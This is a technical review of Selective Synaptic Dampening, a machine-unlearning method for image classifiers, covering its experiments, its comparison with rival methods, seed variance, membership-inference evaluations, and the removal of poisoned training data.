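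A software documentation page, eval-learn's *SSD*, describes a rule for image generators that has no threshold. It multiplies every parameter by

$$\frac{F_{\text{retain}}}{F_{\text{retain}} + \alpha F_{\text{forget}}}$$

With α = 1, this edit halves a parameter that is equally important to both sets, while SSD would leave it unchanged. Raising α strengthens this edit but weakens the one SSD makes. Code called SSD may therefore need very different settings from the original.

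*FiCABU* keeps the Fisher score but adds two small circuits to a chip, one to square and sum gradients and one to select and shrink parameters. The circuits perform these steps 11.7 and 7.9 times as fast, respectively, as the chip's general-purpose core. Combined with the early stopping and depth rule described earlier, they reduced energy use on CIFAR-20 to 6.5% of what SSD needed on a chip without the circuits. Early stopping accounted for most of the reduction.

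Instead of editing weights individually, Hatami and colleagues' method, DAMP, searches each layer's features for directions specific to the forget class and removes those directions from the weights by projection. This could help when knowledge of a class is spread thinly across thousands of weights, none of which has a high importance ratio.

Saliency unlearning (SalUn), which Fan and colleagues proposed in 2023, resembles SSD more closely because it also begins by selecting weights. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes SalUn as finding the weights that matter to the forget set, freezing all the others, and then training the selected ones. The gradients only determine which weights may change, and training then sets their new values, which can be larger or smaller than before. The result therefore also depends on the training objective, the learning rate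 and the number of steps, none of which SSD has.

The two methods can also select different weights. Suppose a weight scores 5 on both the forget set and the full training set. Its importance ratio is 1, so SSD leaves it unchanged, but SalUn's mask, which is based only on the forget set, could include it. Suppose another weight scores 0.1 on the forget set and 0.005 on the full set. With α = 10, SSD would shrink it to 5% of its original value, while a mask that takes only the highest forget-set scores would probably leave it frozen. SalUn therefore relies more on its training step to protect knowledge that the two sets share.

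## The original experiments on image classifiers

Foster and colleagues first tested SSD by making a ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer forget whole classes, subclasses and random images. They used the same classes as Chundawat and colleagues: babies, lamps, mushrooms, rockets and sea pictures, each of which is a class in CIFAR-100 and a subclass in CIFAR-20. They also tested forgetting five CIFAR-20 superclasses, one at a time, and individual people in a face recognition network.

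The experiments compared Selective Synaptic Dampening with Bad Teacher, UNSIR, random relabelling and plain fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains the original network for five more passes over the retain set and relies on the network forgetting the forget set without any other step. Fisher forgetting was so slow that it was tested on only four requests, all with ResNet18.

As Lanyon and colleagues point out, every edit for a given dataset and architecture started from the same trained network, so another training seed might have given different results. Foster and colleagues used the rockets and "vehicles 2" classes for tuning, so the other classes are a fairer test.

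### What the scores measure

Muizz and colleagues, who follow the same protocol, treat the accuracies as test accuracies, and the original results support this reading. The unedited ResNet18 correctly classified 95.3% of randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images, but its retain accuracy was 90.7%. Randomly chosen training images should be no easier to classify than the rest of the training set, so the retain accuracy was almost certainly measured on test images.

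The membership attack is crude because it uses only one number per image, the entropy of the network's output. Entropy is low when the network puts nearly all its probability on one class, as it tends to do for training images, and high when it spreads the probability across many classes.

Entropy does not depend on which class the network predicts. A network that gives a picture of a rocket a 98% chance of being a mushroom can have the same entropy as one that gives it a 98% chance of being a rocket. The attack would treat both as signs that the picture was in the training data.

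### Whole classes

Using SSD to remove the rocket class from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 cut forget accuracy from 80.90% to zero and retain accuracy from 76.27% to 74.54%. The attack score fell from 93.4% to 2.2%, close to the retrained network's 1.0%. SSD changed about 190,000 parameters, or 1.7% of the total. Fewer changes may be enough, since Muizz and colleagues removed CIFAR-100 classes with a stricter threshold that changed only 0.23% of the parameters.

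The table gives results for several classes, in percent. Forget accuracy after SSD was zero in every row.

| Class removed | Network | Retain accuracy: original | SSD | Retrained | Attack score: original | SSD | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets (CIFAR-100) | ResNet18 | 76.3 | 74.5 | 72.8 | 93.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Mushrooms (CIFAR-100) | ResNet18 | 76.3 | 75.6 | 72.9 | 95.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
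| Vegetables (CIFAR-20) | ResNet18 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 89.5 | 17.0 | 9.7 |
| Rockets (CIFAR-100) | Vision Transformer | 88.9 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 94.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Mushrooms (CIFAR-100) | Vision Transformer | 88.9 | 88.8 | 90.0 | 92.8 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Vehicles 2 (CIFAR-20) | Vision Transformer | 95.7 | 93.1 | 94.9 | 84.0 | 7.0 | 23.0 |

On ResNet18, SSD appears to preserve more accuracy than retraining does, probably because Foster and colleagues' retrained networks were trained less well than the original. Those networks lost more than three points, although dropping one class out of 100 should make the task slightly easier. In Muizz and colleagues' experiments, retraining raised accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes from 77.3% to 77.7%. The 1.7 points that SSD lost when forgetting the rocket class are therefore better regarded as damage than as a move towards the accuracy of a well-retrained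 network.

The retrained Vision Transformer is also an imperfect reference because it may already have learned a good deal about rockets and mushrooms in pre-training. According to Muizz and colleagues, the SSD experiments used a version pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Retraining it took about as long as retraining the far smaller ResNet18, so retraining presumably started from the pre-trained weights.

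The table leaves out the classes with poor results: babies on ResNet18, and lamps and electrical devices on the Vision Transformer. For babies, Foster and colleagues report in an appendix that raising α from 10 to 20 brought retain accuracy back to 72.98%.

Even the successes are less impressive than they look, because zero forget accuracy is easy to reach for a whole class. Muizz and colleagues disabled the class's output and left the rest of the network unchanged. On CIFAR-100, the resulting network was 0.33 points from a retrained one on their combined accuracy measure, compared with about 0.5 for SSD. It also gave 45.0% of the forgotten test images the same label as the retrained network did, compared with 39.6% for SSD. On CIFAR-10, SSD matched slightly more of the retrained network's labels, at 65.5% to 62.4%. On these measures, SSD's changes inside the network had little advantage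 over disabling one output.

### Faces

For the face test, Foster and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on 17,534 photographs of 105 celebrities, collected from Pinterest. They removed one person at a time and averaged the results over five people.

| | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5 | 97.8 | 34.4 |
| Retrained | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SSD | 98.4 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
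| Bad Teacher | 96.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| UNSIR | 99.9 | 90.5 | 8.5 |
| Random relabelling | 100.0 | 0.0 | 8.9 |

SSD removed each person with almost no loss of performance on the remaining data, while UNSIR left the network recognising nine in ten photographs of the person it was meant to forget. The drop in attack score is weaker evidence of forgetting here than on CIFAR, because the attack identified only a third of the forget set as training data even before the edit.

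Retraining, UNSIR and random relabelling all ended with higher retain accuracy than the original network, which was evidently undertrained. SSD does no training, so it can't correct this.

### Subclasses

Switching off an output doesn't work when the forget set is a subclass, because the model must still use that output for the rest of the superclass. The table shows the attack scores, in percent, for the five CIFAR-20 subclasses.

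| Subclass | ResNet18: original | SSD | Retrained | Vision Transformer: original | SSD | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 90.4 | 1.4 | 44.8 | 91.6 | 77.2 | 77.4 |
| Lamp | 83.4 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 81.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Mushroom | 86.8 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 77.8 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Rocket | 89.4 | 10.8 | 3.9 | 80.4 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Sea | 90.8 | 21.8 | 52.1 | 88.4 | 82.2 | 66.0 |

SSD made opposite mistakes on the two networks when forgetting the sea pictures. On ResNet18 it over-forgot, leaving forget accuracy at 75.35%, compared with 91.47% for the network retrained without those pictures. The edited network's attack score was also 30 points below the retrained network's, which means it made low-confidence predictions on pictures that should have been fairly easy to classify.

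SSD made the Vision Transformer forget too little about sea pictures. Retraining lowered their attack score from 88.4% to 66.0%, but SSD lowered it only to 82.2%. The network remained more confident about those pictures than one that had never trained on them. Forget accuracy hardly shows the problem, because it was similar after SSD (97.05%) and retraining (95.12%). The stricter threshold for subclasses on the Vision Transformer may partly explain why the network forgot too little.

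The ResNet18 results for the rocket class are harder to interpret. Forget accuracy was 2.2%, compared with 10.7% for the retrained network, which suggests that SSD forgot too much. But the attack score was 10.8%, compared with 3.9%, which suggests that it forgot too little. A network that is confidently wrong about some rocket images could produce both results, because the attack responds to confidence whether or not the answer is right.

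### How the rivals compare

Foster and colleagues concluded that SSD was, on average, the method closest to retraining. This can be checked against their published attack scores. For each group of five classes, the table gives the average distance, in percentage points, between a method's attack score and the retrained network's.

| Task | Network | SSD | Bad Teacher | UNSIR | Random relabelling | Fine-tuning |
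|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 classes | ResNet18 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 38.6 | 16.2 |
| CIFAR-100 classes | Vision Transformer | 6.5 | 7.2 | 16.3 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-20 classes | ResNet18 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 27.1 | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-20 classes | Vision Transformer | 6.0 | 8.7 | 34.9 | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-20 subclasses | ResNet18 | 16.9 | 21.4 | 29.7 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-20 subclasses | Vision Transformer | 4.5 | 30.9 | 18.6 | 29.8 | 8.1 |

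The results support the conclusion. SSD comes first in only two of the six rows, but it comes second in the other four, and each of its rivals does badly somewhere. Bad Teacher, for example, pushes the attack score to almost zero on every task, which is close to the right score for mushrooms but far too low for the sea.

Matching the attack score isn't enough by itself, though. UNSIR has the smallest gap in the first row, but after it was applied the network still recognised between 12% and 29% of the pictures in each class it was meant to forget. Fine-tuning comes closest for subclasses on ResNet18, but it lowered retain accuracy by about ten points. Five more passes over familiar data shouldn't do that much harm, so the learning rate was probably too high, and a better-tuned version might have been a stronger baseline.

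### A hundred random images

In the last task, the forget set was 100 CIFAR-10 images, chosen at random separately for each run. The table gives average results in percent.

| | ResNet18: retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Attack score | Vision Transformer: retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.7 | 95.3 | 75.8 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 90.8 |
| Retrained | 91.5 | 94.1 | 74.2 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
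| SSD | 88.7 | 93.6 | 72.7 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 85.5 |
| Bad Teacher | 90.2 | 90.0 | 49.3 | 97.6 | 86.8 | 33.5 |
| Random relabelling | 90.2 | 59.0 | 25.2 | 97.6 | 73.5 | 10.4 |

Foster and colleagues observe that SSD performs much like retraining here, but so does the untouched network. On ResNet18, the untouched network's attack score is 1.6 points above the retrained network's, and SSD's is 1.6 points below it. On the Vision Transformer, the untouched network's score differs from the retrained network's by one point and SSD's by six. The test is useful mainly for exposing methods that overshoot, as Bad Teacher and random relabelling do.

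*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) includes a lemma that explains why. If a network never trained on a randomly chosen set of images, its accuracy on them should be close to its test accuracy, since both sets are unseen, provided both are large enough. A good network has high test accuracy, so successful forgetting should lower forget accuracy only slightly. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) leaves forget accuracy out of its random-image test, on the grounds that the forgotten images belong to classes the network is meant to keep.

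The experiments show the damage to the network more clearly than the forgetting. SSD lowered ResNet18's accuracy on the data it was meant to keep by two percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs. Since an edited network is unlikely to do much better than the original, a spread that wide means some runs lost far more than two points. The Vision Transformer lost 0.9 points on average.

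SSD may not have a sensible target in this task. The classifier relies on much the same features for the retained images as for the forgotten ones, so few parameters should matter only for the forgotten ones. Those that pass the threshold may do so because of one or two unusual images.

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, studied this problem in a different kind of edit, which removes the directions in one layer that best separate the forgotten data from the rest. They show that these directions are noise when the forget set is a random sample. As a control, they removed directions computed from a random set of images the network was supposed to keep. On ResNet18, this changed the network's behaviour on the forgotten images almost as much as the intended edit did. Most of the effect was a general loss of confidence.

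Foster and colleagues ran no such control for SSD. They list measuring and improving the forgetting of random subsets as future work, because the parameters that matter for the forgotten images overlap heavily with those that matter for other images.

### Fisher forgetting

The method most similar to SSD at the time was Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to every parameter instead of shrinking a few. Foster and colleagues compared the two on ResNet18. Times are in seconds and include loading the network and measuring the result.

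| Request | Retain accuracy (%): retrained | Fisher | SSD | Time: retrained | Fisher | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles 2, CIFAR-20 class | 82.1 | 5.8 | 83.0 | 441 | 5,871 | 122 |
| Rockets, CIFAR-100 class | 72.8 | 1.2 | 74.5 | 1,805 | 28,744 | 120 |
| Rockets, CIFAR-20 subclass | 81.5 | 5.2 | 82.4 | 453 | 6,154 | 121 |
| 100 random CIFAR-10 images | 91.5 | 12.7 | 88.7 | 308 | 3,225 | 121 |

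Fisher forgetting reduced the network's accuracy to about chance level, which is 5% with 20 classes, 1% with 100 and 10% with ten. Its forget accuracy of zero on the two whole classes is therefore not evidence of selective forgetting.

It was also slow, taking eight hours to remove the rockets from CIFAR-100, 16 times as long as retraining and 240 times as long as SSD. The running time grew almost in proportion to the number of classes, from 3,225 seconds with ten classes to about 6,000 with 20 and 28,744 with 100. This would be expected if the code computes a gradient for every possible label of every image. Golatkar and colleagues' formula averages over the labels that the network might give, whereas SSD uses only the label in the training data.

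The collapse in accuracy is less conclusive than the running times. Golatkar and colleagues designed their method for an easier setting, a small convolutional network pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate. This setup helps because the method assumes that training with and without the forget set leads to similar parameters. They called forgetting without pre-training an open challenge, and Foster and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet18 that had not been pre-trained. The outcome also depends on how much noise the method adds. Foster and colleagues report 50 tuning runs for SSD but no search over the amount of noise.

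Fisher forgetting reduced accuracy even in its original experiments. When Golatkar and colleagues used it to remove 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class, the error on the retain set rose from zero to 8.0%, and the test error rose from 14.4% to 19.8%. Retraining without those images left the test error almost unchanged at 14.6%.

### Running time

Using SSD to make a network trained on CIFAR-100 forget the rocket class took 120 seconds for ResNet18 and 656 seconds for the Vision Transformer. Most of that time was overhead, since loading and measuring the unedited networks took 111 and 470 seconds. The table subtracts this overhead for the mushroom class, for which the paper gives a complete set of times.

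| Method | ResNet18: total seconds | Without overhead | Vision Transformer: total seconds | Without overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 118 | 8 | 651 | 176 |
| Bad Teacher | 119 | 9 | 603 | 128 |
| UNSIR | 138 | 27 | 892 | 417 |
| Random relabelling | 146 | 36 | 1,072 | 597 |
| Fine-tuning | 156 | 46 | 1,422 | 947 |
| Retraining | 1,810 | 1,699 | 1,949 | 1,474 |

SSD itself took less than a hundredth of the time needed for retraining on ResNet18 and about an eighth on the Vision Transformer, where times varied by a minute or more between runs. Its advantage is smaller on the Vision Transformer because scoring the training set is much slower on the larger network, while retraining takes about as long on both. On ResNet18, the times for SSD and Bad Teacher are too close to rank.

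Reusing stored full-set scores cut the running time by 84% when Foster and colleagues measured it on the CIFAR-20 rockets. The same reduction would bring the 8 seconds in the table down to just over one, and the 176 seconds down to about 28, much faster than Bad Teacher. All these times are for the released code; the corrected version is much slower.

### No guarantee

Foster and colleagues first acknowledge that SSD is not certified, meaning that no theorem guarantees it has removed the influence of a given example. The same is true of every other method they tested. They also raise concerns about how to choose α and λ, and about how many forgetting requests a network can handle without a repair step.

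Bhattacharjee and colleagues call a deletion exact if it produces the same model as retraining, certified if the two models are provably close in a statistical sense, and heuristic if it offers no guarantee. By these definitions, SSD is heuristic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that no test of a network's outputs can make up for the missing guarantee. For any network that gives the right outputs, one can build another with identical outputs that still holds all the original network's features in a hidden layer, connected to the output by weights of zero. Forget accuracy and membership attacks on the outputs would give the same results for both. All the evidence of forgetting in the original SSD experiments comes from such output tests.

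Guaranteed forgetting is possible with some simpler models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an image classifier from hand-designed filters and a linear layer, which they fit with an exact formula. To delete a training image, they subtract its contribution from stored sums and recheck the few later choices that might change. The result matched retraining in all 2,400 deletion requests they tested, but the classifier got only 49% of CIFAR-10 test images right, against about 91% for Foster and colleagues' ResNet18. Replacing the filters with a large pre-trained network raised accuracy to 98%, but the guarantee then did not cover the pre-training data.

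## Retests across trained models and single records

Foster and colleagues edited only one trained network for each dataset and architecture. To find out how much this matters, Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 ResNet18 networks on each of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20, changing only the training seed. They ran each unlearning method ten times on every network. They removed five classes from each dataset and five subclasses from CIFAR-20, and measured accuracy on test images.

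### Two sources of variation

The outcome of a run depends on the trained network and on any random choices made during unlearning. In SSD's original code, the only such choice is how the images are shuffled into batches. The variance of an outcome such as retain accuracy (its squared standard deviation) is the sum of two parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{overall}} = \sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$$

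The training part measures how much a method's average result differs from one trained network to another. The unlearning part measures how much repeated runs on the same network differ. If researchers average the results over $I$ trained networks with $J$ runs on each, the variance of that average is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

More runs on the same network reduce only the part of the variance that comes from unlearning. When the original SSD code removed whole classes, the variance in retain accuracy averaged about 120 between trained networks and 40 between unlearning runs on the same network. The average of ten runs on one network therefore has a variance of 120 + 40/10 = 124, or a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and even a thousand runs would leave it at about 11. With one run on each of ten networks, the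 variance is 160/10 = 16 and the standard deviation is 4 points.

The table gives the standard deviation between trained networks, in percentage points, calculated from the average training variances.

| Method | Whole classes: forget accuracy | Whole classes: retain accuracy | Subclasses: forget accuracy | Subclasses: retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 0.3 | 11.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
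| SSD, corrected code | 21.3 | 9.6 | 17.2 | 0.8 |
| LFSSD, original code | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| LFSSD, corrected code | 0.0 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| UNSIR | 6.2 | 0.2 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| Random relabelling | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.2 |

The original SSD code forgot whole classes consistently, but the damage to the rest of the network varied widely, including by class. The training variance had a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 195 across the ten dataset and class combinations, so a few classes must account for much of it. One network may be fairly representative for the other classes, but researchers can't know which classes those are without training several.

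With the corrected code, SSD's forget accuracy has a standard deviation of 21 points, which means that SSD removed the class from some networks and left much of it in others. Much of this variation may come from the threshold, which Lanyon and colleagues did not retune for the corrected code. Their conclusion that the corrections make the methods more stable across training seeds holds for retain accuracy but not for SSD's forget accuracy, which became far less stable.

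The corrected LFSSD was much steadier on whole classes. Its forget accuracy did not measurably vary and its retain accuracy varied by only 0.2 points, making it as steady as random relabelling. It was less steady on subclasses, where its forget accuracy varied by 6.6 points, compared with 0.3 for the original LFSSD code.

A small spread doesn't always mean good unlearning, though. A method that left every network with a forget accuracy of zero would have no spread, even if retrained networks classified 80% of the images correctly. Some of the original LFSSD code's consistency on subclasses may come from the over-forgetting seen in Foster and colleagues' tests.

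### How many networks a reliable result needs

Lanyon and colleagues also calculated how many trained networks an experiment would need for a 95% confidence interval one percentage point wide, meaning half a point either side of the average. The number is approximately

$$I \approx (2 \times 1.96)^2\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

The squared factor is about 15.4. For the corrected SSD's forget accuracy, the training variance is 455 and the unlearning variance is zero, which gives about 7,000 networks.

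| Method, removing whole classes | Networks needed for forget accuracy | Networks needed for retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 3 | 1,973 |
| SSD, corrected code | 6,996 | 1,429 |
| LFSSD, original code | 1 | 171 |
| LFSSD, corrected code | 1 | 1 |
| Bad Teacher | 45 | 2 |
| UNSIR | 736 | 1 |

Training and editing 1,973 networks would take more than three weeks on one graphics card at the average times Lanyon and colleagues report, and 6,996 would take more than four months. Few researchers would do this to evaluate one method. Accepting an interval two points wide reduces the number of networks needed for the original SSD code to 494, which is still far more than researchers normally train.

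These figures are averages over classes that differ greatly. The formula also assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which Lanyon and colleagues warn may be a poor approximation for accuracies near 0% or 100%. They had to train 75 networks to establish that one would be enough for the corrected LFSSD.

The results make small differences in the original SSD experiments hard to interpret. Starting every method from the same network does little to reduce this uncertainty, because the other methods' retain accuracy hardly changes between networks and almost all the variation in a comparison comes from SSD. If SSD lost 1.7 points of retain accuracy when it removed the rockets from one network, it might lose ten points on another. The drop to 44% when it removed the babies might be smaller on a different network.

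Repeated runs on one network can make such results look far more precise than they are. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (2024), a later paper from SSD's designers, lists SSD results for five forgotten classes on a classifier with a retain accuracy of about 94% before editing. After editing, retain accuracy ranged from 0.82% to 85.96%, depending on the class, but the reported spread between runs was at most 0.01 points. The unedited network's accuracy had no spread, so the runs presumably all began with the same network.

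Lanyon and colleagues also ran smaller experiments with other unlearning methods on a search-ranking model and a language model, and the results again depended strongly on the training seed.

### Asking for every record in turn

Most experiments test a few forget sets, but a deletion request could be for any record. The coverage test in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (November 2026) measures how many possible single-record requests a method can fulfil.

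The training data contains every colour-shape pair exactly once. Its three versions use four, eight and 16 colours with as many shapes, giving 16, 64 and 256 pairs. A small network scores each pair and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. After training, all the pairs are about equally probable. Deleting "red circle" should reduce its probability to almost zero and leave the other pairs equally probable. The researchers tried to delete each pair in turn, starting from the original network every time.

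To check the result, they drew samples from the edited network and counted how often each pair appeared. With 256 pairs, they drew 1,020 samples, so a retained pair should appear about four times. A detector flagged a pair as deleted if the pair appeared unusually rarely. The method "covered" a pair if the detector flagged it in at least 90% of trials after a request to delete it, and in no more than 5% of trials after a request to delete any other pair.

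The table gives the percentage of pairs covered. NegGrad+ raises the loss on the requested pair while training on the rest. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the requested pair's probability relative to the original network, and both NPO versions in the table also protect the retained pairs.

| Method | 16 pairs | 64 pairs | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100 | 100 | 100 |
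| SSD (α = 10, λ = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the retained pairs | 52.1 | 0 | 0 |
| NegGrad+ | 60.4 | 2.1 | 16.5 |
| NPO with training on the retained pairs | 97.9 | 21.4 | 2.5 |
| NPO with the retained pairs' relative probabilities held steady | 89.6 | 29.2 | 3.3 |

Many configurations besides SSD also had zero coverage. Of the 18 tested, not counting retraining and the unedited network, 11 had zero coverage with 16 pairs and 15 had zero coverage with 256 pairs.

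Plain gradient ascent and SSD failed in different ways. Gradient ascent, which only raises the loss on the requested pair, almost eliminated that pair but badly distorted the probabilities of the others, so the detector flagged pairs that nobody had asked to delete. SSD had no discernible effect on this test. With 256 pairs, the detector flagged the requested pair in 1.83% of trials after SSD and 1.84% with the unedited network, and the figures for the smaller versions were just as close.

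The amount of training also matters for many of the other methods. Most of them made 80 updates to the network, compared with 800 for the original training. In a separate test with a different detector, fine-tuning for 800 updates covered all 256 pairs, but that is as many updates as retraining uses. SSD edits the network only once, so its number of updates can't be increased.

### Did the threshold select anything?

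One possible explanation for SSD's score is that no parameter had an importance ratio above 10. Whether this happened can only be inferred from the published figures, which suggest that SSD changed at least some parameters for 256 pairs.

After each deletion, the researchers measured the probability of the requested pair as a percentage of an equal share (1/256), then averaged these percentages over all the requests. If SSD had never changed a parameter, the average would be exactly 100%, because the 256 probabilities from one network must sum to 1. The reported average is 100.023%, so SSD must have changed the network for at least some requests, but on average it very slightly raised the probability it was meant to lower. Retraining reduced the average to 0.026%.

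For the smaller versions, a rough calculation suggests that the threshold selected few parameters or none. Consider a weight that carries the input "red" into the network. Assume that all pairs are equally probable and that the weight affects the score of every red pair equally. With $k$ colours, the squared gradient is proportional to $(1-1/k)^2$ for a red pair and $1/k^2$ for any other pair. One pair in $k$ is red, so the importance ratio for deleting a red pair is

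$$\frac{(1-1/k)^2}{\frac{1}{k}(1-1/k)^2 + (1-\frac{1}{k})\frac{1}{k^2}} = k-1$$

This gives ratios of 3, 7 and 15 for the three versions, and only the last is above the threshold of 10. The true ratios will vary, because a weight's effect also depends on the shape. With only 16 pairs, the $1/f$ limit makes the test especially strict, so a parameter would have to matter more than 25 times as much to the requested pair as to the average retained pair.

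A lower threshold might not have helped much. If every parameter in this network were zero, all the pairs would get the same score and therefore the same probability. The trained network already behaves almost exactly this way. To forget the red circle, it has to learn an exception, and shrinking weights towards zero is a poor way to create one. The diagonal Fisher method, which can move parameters in either direction, lowered the requested pair's average probability to 93% of an equal share, but it also covered none of the 256 pairs.

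The coverage test is strong evidence against using SSD with these settings to delete arbitrary records from this kind of model. It is much weaker evidence about image classifiers, where forgetting rockets is a different task because SSD can remove an ability by shrinking the weights that support it.

Single-image deletion in classifiers is harder to judge. The researchers also trained 502 classifiers on photographs of pets and aircraft, including networks retrained without one image. The test missed many of these deletions at the permitted false-alarm rate, even though retraining had certainly removed the image. On such a test, an unlearning method that removed nothing could look as successful as retraining.

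### SSD's place in larger benchmarks

The largest of these comparisons, *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), did not include SSD. It tested 18 unlearning methods, including Fisher forgetting, Bad Teacher and SalUn, on five image datasets, using ResNet18 and a small vision transformer with ten random initialisations of each.

Cadet and colleagues used a random 10% of the training data as the forget set, so under the $1/f$ limit SSD would have changed nothing unless α was below its usual 10. They did tune every method they tested, with three searches of 100 trials each.

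After tuning, ordinary fine-tuning was a reliable baseline, which adds to the suspicion that Foster and colleagues' version had a badly chosen learning rate. The two most consistent methods were Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose. Masked Small Gradients combines gradients that favour the retain set and oppose the forget set, then resets the weights with the smallest combined gradients. Convolution Transpose transposes the weights in the convolutional layers. Both then train on the retain set, whereas SSD does no repair training.

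A smaller benchmark, *Gone but Not Forgotten* (Grimes, Abidi and colleagues, 2024), did include SSD. It gave each method 100 tuning trials, then repeatedly used the method to remove a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data from a ResNet18. Bad Teacher soon reduced test accuracy to chance, while the other methods, including SSD, kept it steady or raised it.

This is more encouraging than the repeated class deletions described earlier, but it covers only accuracy, which an unedited network also keeps. SSD must also forget the chosen data, and Grimes and colleagues published no figures on how much it had forgotten. They did find that methods that defeated a basic membership attack did not necessarily defeat stronger ones.

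### Attacks tailored to each image

The basic attacks use one rule for every image, so their results can reflect how easy an image is to classify rather than whether the network trained on it.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, tested a stronger attack called U-LiRA, which builds a separate rule for each image:

1. Train many networks with the image and apply the unlearning method to them.
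2. Train many others without the image.
3. Record the probability $p$ that each network gives to the correct label, converted to $\log(p/(1-p))$.
4. Fit one bell curve to the values from the unlearned networks and another to those from the networks that never trained on the image.
5. Check which curve better fits the value from the network under attack.

Suppose networks that never trained on a picture typically give its correct label a probability of 90%, or 2.2 on the converted scale, while unlearned networks typically give it 30%, or −0.85. Assume both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the network under attack gives the label 38%, or −0.5, the attack calculates a 97% chance that it was trained on the picture and then made to forget it.

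The basic attack would probably score the same low confidence as successful forgetting, but U-LiRA can detect over-forgetting as well as incomplete forgetting. It should therefore easily identify a ResNet18 from which SSD has removed the baby subclass.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet18 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and made 40 edited copies of each, removing 200 images of one class from each copy. Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and a basic attack guessed membership correctly more than 78% of the time. The two best unlearning methods reduced the basic attack's accuracy to below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Against the same methods, U-LiRA beat guessing by two to three times as many percentage points as the basic attack did.

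That study did not include SSD among its seven image methods. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) also omitted SSD from the ten existing methods that it attacked with U-LiRA and compared with its own. However, Hayes and colleagues found that the basic attack and U-LiRA ranked methods in a similar order, so SSD's comparisons with other methods may be more trustworthy than its absolute attack scores.

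They also found that unlearning often made images in the retain set easier to identify as training data. With NegGrad+, this happened to nearly 70% of the retained images they examined. They think extra training on the retain set may be responsible. SSD does no such training, so it may avoid this side effect, but their experiments can't confirm that.

*Learning with Unlearning* tested SSD with U-LiRA. For class deletion, SSD was the strongest of the existing methods tested. For the deletion of single CIFAR-10 images, no method produced results clearly different from the original network's. Removing one image from tens of thousands may change the outputs too little for the attack to detect, so this result does not show a weakness specific to SSD. Measured leakage was lower with the basic attack than with U-LiRA in 48 of 54 comparisons.

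An attacker with access to the original network and the forget set could run the corrected SSD code, which is deterministic, and check whether the result matches the network under attack. A retrained network would almost never match. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) shows more generally that when training is sufficiently random, no deterministic method can meet the paper's strict definition of unlearning, which requires that an attacker be unable to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one.

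## Removing poisoned and mislabelled data

The experiments so far assume that the owner knows exactly which examples the network should forget. This is reasonable for a deletion request, but not for tampered data. A company that collects training images from the web may discover that an attacker planted some of them, but checking a sample by hand will find only some of the planted images. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) named the task of repairing a network from such a partial list "corrective unlearning". On one version of the task, SSD did better than every other method they tested, including retraining.

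Their BadNet attack turns 0.3% of an image's pixels white in the bottom right-hand corner (about three pixels in a CIFAR picture) and changes the image's label to the first class in the dataset, which in CIFAR-10 is aeroplanes. A network trained on these images learns to classify pictures with the white pixels as aeroplanes, but it still classifies ordinary pictures normally. *Potion*, a paper by Schoepf and colleagues on this problem, gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign with a small mark on it for a green light.

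Goel and colleagues planted 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then gave each unlearning method a random 10% to 100% of the poisoned images. They used a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, for CIFAR-10 and a much larger WideResNet for CIFAR-100. They measured success by adding the trigger to test images and counting how many the network put in their true class. This is a harder test than forget accuracy, because the network has to classify a frog with white pixels as a frog, not just stop classifying it as an aeroplane.

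### Why retraining fails

Retraining without the poisoned images works almost perfectly if the owner has found all of them. But with 500 poisoned images, it did not help when the owner had found fewer than 80%. Even at 80%, 100 poisoned images remain in the training data, and in the smallest version of the experiment, a total of 100 was enough to plant the trigger.

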